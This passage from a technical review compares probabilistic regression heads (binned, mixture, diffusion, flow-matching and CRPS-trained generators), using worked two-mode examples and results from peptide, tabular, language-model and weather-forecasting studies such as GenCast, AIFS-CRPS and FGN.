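Rehman and colleagues compared these heads on peptides, short chains of amino acids. Each model generated atom positions, and a correction step then reweighted or resampled them using the known physical energy. The score is the distance between the energy distribution of the corrected samples and that of a long physical simulation, so lower is better.

| Model | Tri-alanine (3 amino acids) | Chignolin (10 amino acids) |
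|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 0.60 | 10.8 |
| Autoregressive, Gaussian mixtures | 0.25 | 23.3 |
| Autoregressive, bins | 0.27 | 7.9 |
| Autoregressive, bins, tuned temperature | 0.20 | 1.7 |

On chignolin, the flow's result varied by ±7.2, so its gap to the untuned bins is within the noise. The mixtures did well on the small molecule but badly on the large one, which Rehman and colleagues attribute to collapsing components. Temperature tuning divides the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, which sharpens or flattens every histogram. This changes the learned probabilities. The energy correction could compensate for that here, but most regression problems have no known energy to correct with.

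For targets that are single numbers, Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, ran a broad comparison on 39 datasets. It included models pretrained on many artificial tables, which take a new dataset as input and need no further training. TabPFN outputs bins and TabICL outputs quantiles. The benchmark's main score is a proper scoring rule that adds the integral of the squared predicted density to minus twice the density at the observed value. The average ranks on it (1 is best) were:

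| Model | 1,000 training examples | 20,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 (pretrained, bins) | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| TabICL (pretrained, quantiles) | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Spline flow | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Binned classifier | 9.1 | 5.8 |

Pretraining mattered more than the type of head. Among networks trained from scratch on 20,000 examples, the flow came first, and a mixture density network tied with the binned classifier at 5.8. Only 16 datasets were large enough for that comparison. The binned classifier beat TabPFN on some datasets whose targets take only a few distinct values, where it could put its probability exactly on those values.

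With 20,000 examples, TabICL had the best average rank of all the methods on CRPS (1.7), but its average rank on log-likelihood was 4.3, behind the spline flow. Izbicki and Rodrigues think the likely cause of the lower log-likelihood rank is the conversion from quantiles to a density, which is not needed to compute CRPS.

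## Diffusion and flow-matching heads

Diffusion and flow-matching heads turn random noise into a prediction in many small steps. They can represent separate modes, sharp edges and correlated coordinates, yet they train on squared error, the same loss that makes a point predictor output 0 at x = 9. They do so by solving a different regression problem, in which the network sees a noisy copy of the answer as well as x and learns to remove the noise.

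### Adding noise and removing it

In one training step, the backbone turns x into features h, and a random number generator supplies a noise level t between 0 and 1 and a standard Gaussian value ε with as many coordinates as y. Mixing the target with the noise gives the noisy target

$$y_t=\alpha_t\,y+\sigma_t\,\varepsilon$$

As t rises from 0 to 1, α_t falls from 1 to 0 and σ_t rises from 0 to 1. The numbers below use the simplest schedule, α_t = 1 - t and σ_t = t. A second network, the denoiser D, receives y_t, t and h and tries to output the clean target. Its loss is

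$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(y_t,t,h)-y\rVert^2$$

The gradient also flows back into the backbone, so both networks can train together.

Sampling runs in the opposite direction. It starts at t = 1 with pure Gaussian noise. The denoiser makes a guess ŷ at the clean target, and the noise that would explain y_t is then (y_t - α_t ŷ)/σ_t. Remixing the guess and that noise at a lower noise level s gives the next value. With the simple schedule, this comes to

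$$y_s=\frac{s}{t}\,y_t+\Bigl(1-\frac{s}{t}\Bigr)\hat y$$

A step from t = 0.8 to s = 0.6 therefore moves the current value a quarter of the way towards the guess. The denoiser then makes a new guess from the new value, and this repeats until t = 0. This sampler is deterministic after the first draw. Other samplers replace some of the recovered noise with fresh noise at every step.

### Why conditional means are enough here

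By the derivation for squared error, the best denoiser outputs E[y|y_t, x], the mean of y given the noisy target y_t and the input x. A point predictor outputs only E[y|x], a single value for each x. For a fixed x, the denoiser's output is a function of y_t, and that function determines the whole distribution of y given x.

To see this, write p_t(y_t|x) for the density of the noisy target. The score of this density is the gradient of its logarithm, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. The noisy density is a blend of Gaussians, one centred at α_t y for each possible y:

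$$p_t(y_t\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x)\,\mathcal N(y_t;\,\alpha_t y,\,\sigma_t^2)\,dy$$

Differentiating a Gaussian with respect to y_t multiplies it by (α_t y - y_t)/σ_t². Dividing the result by p_t, as the derivative of a logarithm requires, leaves the average of that factor over the values of y that could have produced y_t. The result is Tweedie's formula:

$$\nabla\log p_t(y_t\mid x)=\frac{\alpha_t\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid y_t,x]-y_t}{\sigma_t^2}$$

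*Energy-Tweedie* (2025) derives it this way, starting from a version that holds for other kinds of noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents the formula in the other direction, as a way to denoise an observation by adding σ² times the score to it. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) credits Vincent with independently discovering that minimising a squared error can teach a network the score.

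A density's score determines the density, because integrating the score gives the log density up to a constant, which must make the total probability 1. The conditional mean at every y_t gives the score, so a network that predicts this mean correctly determines the noisy distribution. When the noise is small, that distribution is close to p(y|x).

### Two point modes

The square example at x = 9 becomes fully solvable if each narrow peak shrinks to a point, so that y is either +a or -a with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of +a given the noisy target is

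$$P(+a\mid y_t)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2\alpha_t a\,y_t/\sigma_t^2)}$$

and averaging +a and -a with these probabilities gives the best denoiser:

$$D(y_t,t)=a\tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha_t a\,y_t}{\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

*Score Shocks* (2026) derives the same tanh shape for two Gaussian peaks of nonzero width.

The function tanh is close to 0 for small arguments and close to ±1 for large ones. When a = 3 and the noisy value is 1, the argument at t = 0.9 is 0.37 and the denoiser outputs 1.06, which lies between the two answers, -3 and 3. At t = 0.5, the argument is 6 and the output is 3.00 to two decimals, because noise of this size would rarely turn an answer of -3 into a value of 1.

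Suppose the sampler starts from a noise value of 0.5 and takes ten equal steps:

| Noise level t | Current value | Denoiser's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 1.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 2.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 3.00 | |

The first prediction is 0, the same as the regression answer. Stepping towards it shrinks the starting value of 0.5 slightly but keeps it positive, so the next prediction is closer to +3. That prediction raises the value, which makes the following prediction larger still, and the sample ends at +3. A start at -0.5 follows the same path with the signs reversed and ends at -3. Half of all Gaussian noise is positive, so half the samples end at each answer.

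*Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) solves the case of two equal point modes exactly. For both deterministic and random samplers, the midpoint between the modes is the dividing line at every noise level. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, a path on the positive side can still cross the midpoint, and it ends at +a with the probability P(+a|y_t) given above. For the path in the table, that probability is about 70% at t = 0.8. The noisy density has a single peak until α_t a exceeds σ_t, which happens in this example when t falls below 0.75.

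A trained denoiser can also locate modes without sampling. *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (2026) holds the noise level fixed and repeatedly feeds the denoiser's output back in as its input. Each run climbs to a peak of the noisy density, so one can count the peaks by starting from many points, though some may be missed. In the example, if noise of standard deviation σ is added to the target without shrinking it, the iteration is y ← 3 tanh(3y/σ²). At σ = 4 every run ends at 0, and at σ = 2 runs end at 2.93 from positive starting points and at -2.93 from negative ones.

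### One step gives the regression answer

At t = 1, the noisy target is pure noise and carries no information about y, so the best guess is E[y|x] whatever the noise value. A sampler that goes from t = 1 to t = 0 in one step outputs this guess, so at x = 9 it always outputs 0, as a point prediction does.

More steps quickly fix this. With the perfect tanh denoiser and equal steps, 100% of samples end more than 0.3 away from both answers with one step, 38% with two, 2.5% with three, 0.2% with four, and about one in 100 million with ten.

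Getting the width of each peak right takes more sampling steps than finding the peaks, so a head with too few steps can find every mode and still be overconfident within each one. In the original square example, the peaks at x = 9 have a standard deviation of 0.08. Ten equal steps produce peaks with a standard deviation of only about 0.05, even with a perfect denoiser, because each step moves towards the average guess and ignores the remaining uncertainty around it. This error disappears as the steps become smaller. Taking more of the steps at low noise levels also helps, because the sampler settles the fine detail there.

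### Flow matching

Flow matching describes the same process as motion. For a target y and a noise value ε, the noisy target y_t = (1 - t)y + tε moves along a straight line as t changes, with constant velocity ε - y. The network v learns to predict this velocity:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(y_t,t,h)-(\varepsilon-y)\rVert^2$$

This is squared error again, so the best output is the average velocity of all the lines that pass through y_t. Since ε = (y_t - (1 - t)y)/t, the velocity of a single line equals (y_t - y)/t, and averaging gives

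$$v(y_t,t,h)=\frac{y_t-D(y_t,t,h)}{t}$$

Sampling starts from noise and follows the velocity field v from t = 1 back to t = 0. A step from t to s subtracts (t - s)v from the current value. Substituting the formula for v gives the update rule of the diffusion sampler above. On this schedule, the two methods differ only in what the network outputs.

Where lines cross, the network learns the average of their velocities. In the two-point example at t = 0.5, a value of 0 could lie halfway between noise of -3 and an answer of +3, or between noise of +3 and an answer of -3. The velocities are +6 and -6, so the network learns 0. Because the learned field has only one velocity at each position and time, Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, attribute the variety of a flow-matching model's outputs to its random starting point. Different starts follow the same field to different ends.

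Some diffusion models predict the noise ε instead of y or the velocity. All three losses have the same optimum, but they weight the noise levels differently, which matters because a real network cannot fit every level perfectly. A given squared error in the predicted y is multiplied by 1/t² in the velocity loss and by ((1 - t)/t)² in the noise loss. Predicting the noise therefore puts almost no weight on errors near t = 1, where sampling determines which of several distant modes the output falls in, and a great deal on errors near t = 0, which affect fine detail.

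### A small denoiser on a large backbone

The denoiser runs at every step while the backbone's features stay the same, so putting most of the weights in the backbone and keeping the denoiser small reduces computation. *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization* (Li, Tian et al., 2024) uses this design in an image generator. Its backbone is a transformer with 407 million weights that predicts an image piece by piece. For each piece, the transformer outputs a feature vector, which a small denoiser uses to turn noise into a short list of continuous numbers describing that piece. Earlier generators of this type used a softmax over a fixed vocabulary of discrete pieces.

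The denoiser adds 21 million weights to the model, an increase of about 5%. It trained on 1,000 noise levels, but 100 steps were enough for sampling and took about 10% of the total running time. A small head also reduces the compute needed for training, because one feature vector from the backbone can be reused for several noise levels. Li and colleagues used four noise levels per image.

They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are closer. In their default setting, the diffusion head scored 3.50 and the softmax 8.79. Most of this gap arose because the diffusion head could use a continuous encoding of the image, which loses less detail than the discrete encoding used with the softmax. When the diffusion head worked with the continuous values from the discrete encoder, before rounding to the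 vocabulary, it scored 7.82, so the head itself accounts for about a fifth of the improvement. Increasing the head's size helped little beyond a point. With a better encoder, denoisers of 2, 21 and 45 million weights scored 3.47, 2.85 and 2.93, while the time per image stayed at about 0.29 seconds.

For ordinary regression, *CARD* (Han, Zheng and Zhou, 2022) first trains a network on squared error, then adds a diffusion model around its prediction f(x). As noise increases, the noisy target drifts towards f(x) instead of 0, and sampling starts from a Gaussian centred on f(x). The denoiser receives x, f(x), the noisy target and the noise level, and predicts the noise. Its task is easier when the conditional mean is informative, because it then only has to model the spread around that mean. In the square example, f(x) is 0 everywhere, so the squared-error network contributes nothing. Han and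 colleagues used 1,000 diffusion steps for both training and sampling.

Physical Intelligence's π family of robot models also uses flow matching to generate movements. According to Jia and colleagues, such controllers usually take nine or more steps.

Other current systems have no small head and use the whole network as the denoiser. Marigold, which estimates depth from a single photograph, adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion and runs all of it at every step. In *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models*, Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues (2025) tested Marigold with 50 steps and ten samples per photograph, so each photograph required 500 runs of the full network. A small head on a backbone would need one run of the backbone and 500 runs of the head, and a mixture density network would need only one run.

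### Fewer steps

The easiest remedy is to follow the path more accurately without retraining the network, using better numerical integration or better spacing of the steps. These methods still rely on the denoiser's average predictions, so they cannot reduce sampling to one step.

Distillation trains a second network to reproduce in one or a few steps what the first does in many. A consistency model learns to output the end of a path from any point on it. In the two-point example, it would map every positive noise value directly to +3 and every negative one to -3. A mean-flow model learns the average velocity over a stretch of time, instead of the velocity at one instant, so it can take the whole stretch in one step. Jia and colleagues note that both approaches make training more demanding. Both also have to learn a harder function. The tanh denoiser changes gently with its input at high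 noise levels, while the one-step map jumps from -3 to +3 at zero. A continuous network can only approximate this jump, so it leaves some probability between the modes, as a normalizing flow does.

*Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026), a method of this kind for images, notes that the denoiser's mean is a single estimate and does not describe all the clean images that fit a noisy one. Two other groups have changed the training loss so that the network learns the full distribution of clean images given the noisy one.

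### Learning the whole distribution at each step

Suppose the network could draw a random clean target from p(y|y_t, x) instead of predicting the average. At t = 1 in the two-point example, it would draw +3 half the time and -3 half the time, so a single step would give a correct sample. At t = 0.8, with a current value of 0.46, it would draw +3 about 70% of the time. The sampler would then step towards the draw just as it does towards the average.

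*Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules* (De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving the denoiser an extra random input and training it with a generalised energy score, which extends the CRPS to targets with several coordinates and includes squared error as a special case. Its test problem resembles the square example, with two Gaussians of width 0.5 centred at (3, 3) and (-3, 3). With few steps, samples from its model were closer to the true distribution than those from an ordinary diffusion model, which needed many steps to do as well. On images, its FID with very few steps was about three times better than ordinary diffusion's when the model received a label and 1.5 times better when it did not.

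With many steps the ranking reversed. Ordinary diffusion gave the best images, and versions trained on a loss between squared error and the energy score came close. De Bortoli and colleagues suspect that small errors in the random draws accumulate over the steps. The same pattern appeared on a robot benchmark of ten long manipulation tasks, where learning the spread helped with 2 and 16 steps and slightly hurt with 50. This fits the theory, because with small steps the sampler needs only the average guess, and learning anything more adds another source of error.

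Kneissl and colleagues avoid the random draws by having the network output a distribution over the noise ε, which, given y_t, is equivalent to a distribution over the clean target. This distribution can be a Gaussian for each coordinate, a mixture of Gaussians for each coordinate, or one Gaussian with correlations between coordinates. Each sampler step then has an exact formula, and training needs no samples. They report that the sampling approach makes training 1.3 to 7 times slower than ordinary diffusion. If the sampler were reduced to one step, the Gaussian version would become the Gaussian head and the mixture version would become a mixture density network.

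They tested these heads on eight standard tabular datasets, with CARD as the ordinary diffusion model, and on larger problems such as the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky wave equation and six-hour forecasts of air temperature over Europe. The results for six of these problems compare ordinary diffusion with the mixture version. Coverage is the share of true values inside the predicted 95% interval, so it should be 95%. The CRPS units differ by row.

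| Problem | CRPS, ordinary | CRPS, mixture | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 2.60 | 2.45 | 57% | 68% |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.30 | 0.24 | 28% | 72% |
| Naval propulsion | 0.79 | 0.54 | 25% | 94% |
| Power plant output | 2.04 | 1.81 | 82% | 87% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.24 | 0.20 | 84% | 100% |
| Air temperature | 0.40 | 0.35 | 97% | 83% |

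The CRPS improved in every row, and the root mean squared error barely changed on the eight tables. The ordinary model's coverage on the tables was poor, ranging from 25% to 86%. Kneissl and colleagues used 50 steps for these, whereas Han and colleagues had used 1,000, and the narrowing that large steps cause may explain part of the shortfall. The mixture version improved coverage on all eight tables but reached 94% on only one.

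On the air temperature, the mixture had a better CRPS but worse coverage, and on the wave equation its intervals were too wide. Kneissl and colleagues attribute the excess width to the sampler, which adds a minimum amount of noise at each step in addition to the learned spread. Multiplying the total variance of each step by a constant of about 0.05 brought coverage on the two wave and fluid equations close to 95% and improved the CRPS by up to a factor of two. This scaling usually increased the root mean squared error, and there is no principled way to choose the constant yet.

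The version with correlations did best on depth estimation. It lowered the average relative error on indoor photographs from 5.96% to 5.67% and had the best average rank over five datasets. On the wave equation, however, its CRPS was 0.34, worse than that of ordinary diffusion.

Kneissl and colleagues also propose estimating epistemic uncertainty from the spread of the learned noise distribution. But in the two-point example, someone who knew p(y|x) exactly would still not know, at t = 0.8, whether a noisy value of 0.46 came from +3 or -3, so even the exact noise distribution has a spread that no amount of data removes. The estimate may still help find inputs that the network handles badly, but it does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

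### Computing a density

A diffusion head produces samples, while a mixture density network or a binned head also gives the density of any target directly. For a deterministic sampler, the density is available from the change-of-variables formula for normalizing flows, applied to every small step. In one dimension, following a target y₀ forwards along the velocity field to its noise value y₁ gives

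$$\log p(y_0\mid x)=\log\varphi(y_1)+\int_0^1\frac{\partial v}{\partial y_t}\,dt$$

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The integral adds up the stretching along the path. For a target with d coordinates, the derivative becomes a sum of d derivatives, one for each coordinate, at every step. That is cheap for a robot arm with seven numbers and expensive for an image, where programs usually estimate the sum from random directions instead.

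Many benchmarks avoid the integral by fitting a Gaussian to the samples and reporting its negative log-likelihood (NLL). Kneissl and colleagues include this metric, and Han and colleagues object to it because it relies on the Gaussian assumption that a generative head is meant to avoid. At x = 9, a sampler that drew from the exact distribution would get the same score as the ideal Gaussian head.

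### How much data the denoiser needs

Guilhoto and colleagues compared flow matching with mixture density networks by test NLL. One test used the equation with a hidden variable r, in which the quantity s either settles or grows without limit. With the smallest training set, 50 examples, the mixture's NLL was 85.6 (standard deviation 6.5 over 12 runs) and flow matching's was 691.2 (standard deviation 146.5). With 10,000 examples the two were similar. On an inverse problem with a wavy curve, much like Bishop's, flow matching also caught up at 10,000 examples but still put too much probability between the branches.

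Guilhoto and colleagues attribute the gap to how each training example changes the model. One target from a rare mode directly raises the weight of a mixture component. In a denoiser, the same target changes the output only near its noisy copies, so the network needs enough examples to learn both the modes and the regions between them. Those regions also determine how many samples go to each mode, which a denoiser can get wrong even when it reproduces the shape of every peak.

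## Heads trained on samples with a scoring rule

A diffusion head needs several steps because its first step can only move toward the average of the possible answers. A generator trained with a scoring rule takes the backbone's features h and a vector of random numbers z, and outputs a prediction ŷ = g(h, z) in one step. Each new draw of z gives a new ŷ, so a thousand runs on the same h give a thousand samples from the predicted distribution.

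Squared error cannot train such a head. Given x, the noise is independent of the target, so the expected squared error of a sample is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat y-y)^2\bigr]=(\mathbb{E}[\hat y]-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)+\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)$$

where m is the conditional mean. Any variation in the output adds to the loss, so the network learns to ignore z and becomes a point predictor. A usable loss must also compare the samples with each other.

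### Distance to the target and distance between samples

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has a form that needs only samples:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|Y-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

Here Y and Y' are two independent samples from the head and y is the observed target. The accuracy term, E|Y - y|, pulls every sample towards the target. It is the absolute error, and a head trained on it alone would minimise it by always outputting the median. The spread term, ½E|Y - Y'|, lowers the loss when the samples differ.

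In the square example at x = 9, treat the two narrow peaks as points at +3 and -3, and suppose that the head outputs +a for half of its noise values and -a for the other half. For any a between 0 and 3, the accuracy term is 3, because moving a sample towards one answer moves it equally far from the other. The spread term is a/2, so the loss is 3 - a/2. For a above 3, the accuracy term is a, so the loss is a/2. The loss is therefore lowest, at 1.5, when a = 3 and the samples match the two answers. Without the spread term, a head that always output 0 would score as well as one that produced both answers. The loss also falls at a constant rate from a = 0, whereas the negative log-likelihood (NLL) barely changes as two merged mixture components start to separate.

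The same calculation works for any pair of answers +r and -r. Since |y| averages 2.5 over [-5, 5], multiplying by 2.5 gives the average over the data:

| Forecast | Accuracy term | Spread term | CRPS | Average over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | r | 0 | r | 2.50 |
| Gaussian with standard deviation r | 1.17r | 0.56r | 0.60r | 1.51 |
| Half the probability at each of ±r | r | 0.50r | 0.50r | 1.25 |

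The averages are close to the scores Baattrup and colleagues measured for the corresponding networks, except that their two-component mixture scored 1.286 instead of 1.25. The difference arises because the real peaks have some width, which adds about 0.28 times that width to the best possible score. The Gaussian in the table is the one that minimises the NLL. Widening it to 1.20r lowers its CRPS slightly, to 0.595r, the lowest any single Gaussian can reach.

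Like a normalizing flow, a generator with continuous noise produces some samples between the modes, and the CRPS penalises them even less than the NLL does. At x = 9, spreading 2% of the probability evenly over the interval between the two answers raises the CRPS by only about 0.0002.

For a target with several coordinates, replacing absolute values with straight-line distances gives the energy score:

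$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

The score stays strictly proper when the distances are raised to a power between 0 and 2. At a power of exactly 2, the spread term cancels the variance of the samples, leaving only the squared distance from their mean to the target. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) points out that any forecast with the right mean then scores equally well, so the noise does not benefit training.

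### Training with two samples

Each sample requires another run of the head, so training uses few of them. This biases the simplest estimate of the spread term, which averages the distances over all N² pairs of samples. N of those pairs compare a sample with itself and contribute zero, so the estimate is on average 1 - 1/N times the true value, or half of it with two samples. If the true distribution and the forecast are both Gaussian, the forecast that minimises the resulting loss has only 38% of the correct standard deviation with two samples and 79% with eight.

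The fair CRPS divides by the number of genuine pairs, N(N - 1), and is correct on average for any N of at least 2. With two samples it becomes

$$\tfrac12|\hat y_1-y|+\tfrac12|\hat y_2-y|-\tfrac12|\hat y_1-\hat y_2|$$

This is zero when the target lies between the samples, and otherwise equals the distance from the target to the nearer sample. At x = 9, a perfect head puts both samples on the wrong answer a quarter of the time, which gives a score of 6, and scores zero otherwise. The average is 1.5, as it should be.

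If one of the two samples hits the target exactly, the formula gives the same score wherever the other lands. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe the general case, in which all samples but one equal the target. They expected such ties to be more common in large models, which usually train with coarsely rounded numbers. Their almost fair CRPS mixes 95% of the fair version with 5% of the uncorrected one. With two samples, this leaves the spread term 2.5% too small, which would make a Gaussian forecast about 5% too narrow.

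### Engression and language models that predict vectors

In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) apply this training method to ordinary regression. Their network turns x and random noise into a sample of y, and is trained to minimise the energy score, which is the CRPS when y is a single number. They prove that with unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent the true conditional distribution learns it at every x in the training range. Averaging many samples drawn at the same x estimates the conditional mean, and sorting them estimates the quantiles.

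Shen and Meinshausen mainly wanted to predict outside the training range. Regression models usually add noise to the output, y = g(x) + η. If the noise is instead added to the input, y = g(x + η), some examples at the edge of the range have positive noise, so their targets are values of g beyond the edge. They prove that when g only rises or only falls and the noise is unbounded, the distributions inside the range determine those outside it. The proof does not cover the square example, where y has two branches.

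They tested the idea on air-quality readings, predicting nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons. They trained networks of three to nine layers, ten times each, on the quarter of the readings with the lowest hydrocarbon levels. Above the training range, the squared-error networks' predictions scattered widely, especially with more layers. Engression followed the data for some distance before its runs began to diverge moderately.

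Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used an energy-score head for text in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*. A standard language model predicts one token at a time with a softmax over its vocabulary. Their model first compresses each group of four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, from which a decoder recovers more than 99.9% of the tokens. A transformer then predicts the next vector, so it needs a quarter as many steps. A softmax over all possible groups of four tokens would be impossibly large, and a diffusion head would need dozens or hundreds of runs per vector, which would cancel the benefit of taking fewer steps.

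The head in Shao and colleagues' model mixes the transformer's features with uniform random noise in a short stack of layers and outputs a vector in one pass. It holds about 10% of the model's weights. Training draws eight samples from the head for each vector but runs the transformer only once. The compressor describes each group of tokens by a Gaussian, so the loss compares the samples with 100 draws from that Gaussian instead of one fixed target. This makes training more stable and adds almost no computation. Shao and colleagues report that the model performs about as well as strong token-by-token models with substantially less computation.

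The head provides no probabilities, which makes some routine operations awkward. To score the model, Shao and colleagues draw two samples, add one point for each that matches the real text and subtract one if they match each other. Like the CRPS, this score combines a reward for accuracy with a penalty for repetition. On ordinary language models, it had a correlation of -0.97 with the usual loss. To lower the sampling temperature to one half, which makes text more predictable, they draw pairs of samples until the two in a pair agree.

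### Why squared error blurs weather forecasts

The largest test of this method has been in weather forecasting. Many neural weather models predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, then use each prediction as the next input until they reach 10 or 15 days. Small errors grow, and by the second week many different states are possible.

Suppose a storm will add 20 m/s to the wind at one of ten grid points, each equally likely. A forecast that picks one point is usually wrong twice, once where it puts the storm and once where the storm occurs, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Its expected total squared error is 720. A forecast of 2 m/s at all ten points has an error of 360, although that weather cannot occur. Longer forecasts allow more possible positions for the storm, so the best forecast under squared error becomes smoother.

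Lang and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) saw this in AIFS, the centre's neural network. Ten days into the forecast, the version trained on squared error had visibly lost fine detail in its wind fields, while individual forecasts from the version trained on the CRPS kept realistic detail throughout. Running several squared-error networks as an ensemble does not solve the problem either, because the ensemble tends to have too little spread.

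### GenCast, AIFS-CRPS and FGN

GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023), samples possible weather by denoising each 12-hour step in several passes. It beat ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

AIFS-CRPS and DeepMind's later FGN (functional generative network) produce each forecast step in one forward pass and train on the CRPS averaged over every location and variable. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe FGN in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*.

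| | GenCast | AIFS-CRPS | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Diffusion | Almost fair CRPS | Fair CRPS |
| Samples compared in training | none | 2 or 4 | 2 |
| Weights | 57 million | 229 million | four networks of 180 million |
| Time step | 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Time for one 15-day forecast | about 8 minutes | about 4 minutes | just under 1 minute |

The times for GenCast and FGN are for Google's TPU chips. The AIFS-CRPS time is for an older Nvidia GPU and includes reading and writing files. All three systems forecast on a grid of about 0.25 degrees, or 30 km, and AIFS-CRPS also has a coarser version.

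Lang and colleagues compared 50-member ensembles from AIFS-CRPS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which has a 9 km grid, over eight months of 2024. AIFS-CRPS improved the scores by 5% to 20% for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere. It did worse high in the atmosphere, where the loss gave errors little weight. Outside the tropics, its ensembles were too spread out for some variables. Lang and colleagues think this is because they took the starting states from the physics-based ensemble, including perturbations designed for a less accurate model.

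FGN's CRPS was better than GenCast's on 99.9% of targets in 2023, by 6.5% on average. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks three to five days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's with one day less lead time, though some of that gain came from FGN's shorter time step. The comparison also favours FGN because it is a much larger model and combines four separately trained networks to represent epistemic uncertainty. But a version with one smaller network and no multi-step training still beat GenCast on almost all targets. Training with the CRPS can therefore match or exceed diffusion here without the extra size, and in an eighth of the running time.

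### Operational forecasts in 2026

Models trained with scoring rules are now used in daily weather forecasting. On 1 July 2025 ECMWF put AIFS ENS, which was developed from AIFS-CRPS and produces 51 forecasts in each run, into service alongside its physics-based ensemble. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on many measures, including surface temperature. According to ECMWF (2026), a second version followed on 12 May 2026, which runs four times a day and adds ECMWF's first operational wave forecasts from a neural network.

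In December 2026 the centre announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead from a model that keeps the design and probabilistic training of AIFS ENS but runs in 24-hour steps on a coarser grid. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that from the second week to the sixth the model matches the skill of the physics-based ensemble, with much smaller systematic errors. The neural networks still depend on a physics-based system. AIFS-CRPS learned from atmospheric states that such a system reconstructs from observations, and each of its forecasts starts from one of these states.

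### Right at every place, wrong as a whole

Scoring every location separately leaves the relations between them unconstrained. Take again the target that is (+1, +1) or (-1, -1) with equal probability, and compare three forecasts that are each correct for the separate coordinates:

| Forecast | CRPS of each coordinate | CRPS of the coordinates' average | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs always agree (correct) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
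| Signs are independent | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Signs always differ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.29 |

The CRPS of the separate coordinates is the same for the forecasts, but the energy score differs. With less extreme correlations, however, the energy score is only weakly sensitive to errors in the correlation. For two Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5, a forecast that treats them as independent but is otherwise correct has an expected energy score of 0.879, against 0.871 for the true distribution, a difference of 0.9%. Shifting a perfect forecast by 0.18 standard deviations in one coordinate raises the score by the same amount. Even at a correlation of 0.9, treating the coordinates as independent raises the score by only 4.3%. The same error raises the NLL by 0.14 at a correlation of 0.5 and by 0.83 at 0.9.

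The average squared distance between two samples depends only on the variances of the separate coordinates. Correlations change how much the distance varies from pair to pair, which only slightly affects the average distance. With few samples per training example, random variation in the loss can easily hide a 1% difference.

FGN relies on its architecture to get the relations between outputs right. A single vector of 32 random numbers supplies all the randomness in a forecast step with 87 million outputs. The vector adjusts the network's normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate values, in the same way at every location. Alet and colleagues suggest that under this constraint, the easiest way to fit all the separate distributions is to learn how the outputs depend on each other, though they acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. In the two-coordinate example, a network whose only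 noise was one coin flip could not make the signs independent, but it could still make them always differ. The constraint rules out many wrong answers but not all of them, so the result also depends on whether the network's shared weights favour the right one.

Training on several successive steps may also help, because an incorrect spatial pattern in the first step makes later forecasts worse at each location. FGN's final training stage covers up to eight steps, and AIFS-CRPS trains on up to twelve.

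Alet and colleagues tested the joint distribution by averaging the forecasts over regions 120 to 3,828 km across and computing the CRPS of the averages, as in the table's middle score column. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on average, even though GenCast's training targets the joint distribution directly. FGN's lead was 7.5% when they used each region's maximum instead of its average. FGN was also 4.8% better at forecasting wind speed, which requires the right relation between the eastward and northward winds.

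Some humidity fields still showed faint honeycomb patterns that matched the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few and force false correlations between neighbouring points. One of the four networks also produced unstable forecasts during validation, so they retrained it from a different random start.

AIFS-CRPS instead uses independent random numbers at every point of its internal grid. Early versions accumulated too much fine detail in fields that should be smooth, and pressure contours became wiggly after several days. Lang and colleagues reduced this by having the network add its predicted change to a coarsened copy of the previous state, so that small errors did not carry over from step to step. For the 2026 version, ECMWF's *aifs ens 2.0* lists a "multi-scale loss" in place of the almost fair CRPS. The name suggests that this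 loss scores patterns of different sizes as well as single points. Like the regional averages, it could then expose a forecast that is wrong even though each coordinate looks correct on its own.

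## Errors in the probability given to each mode

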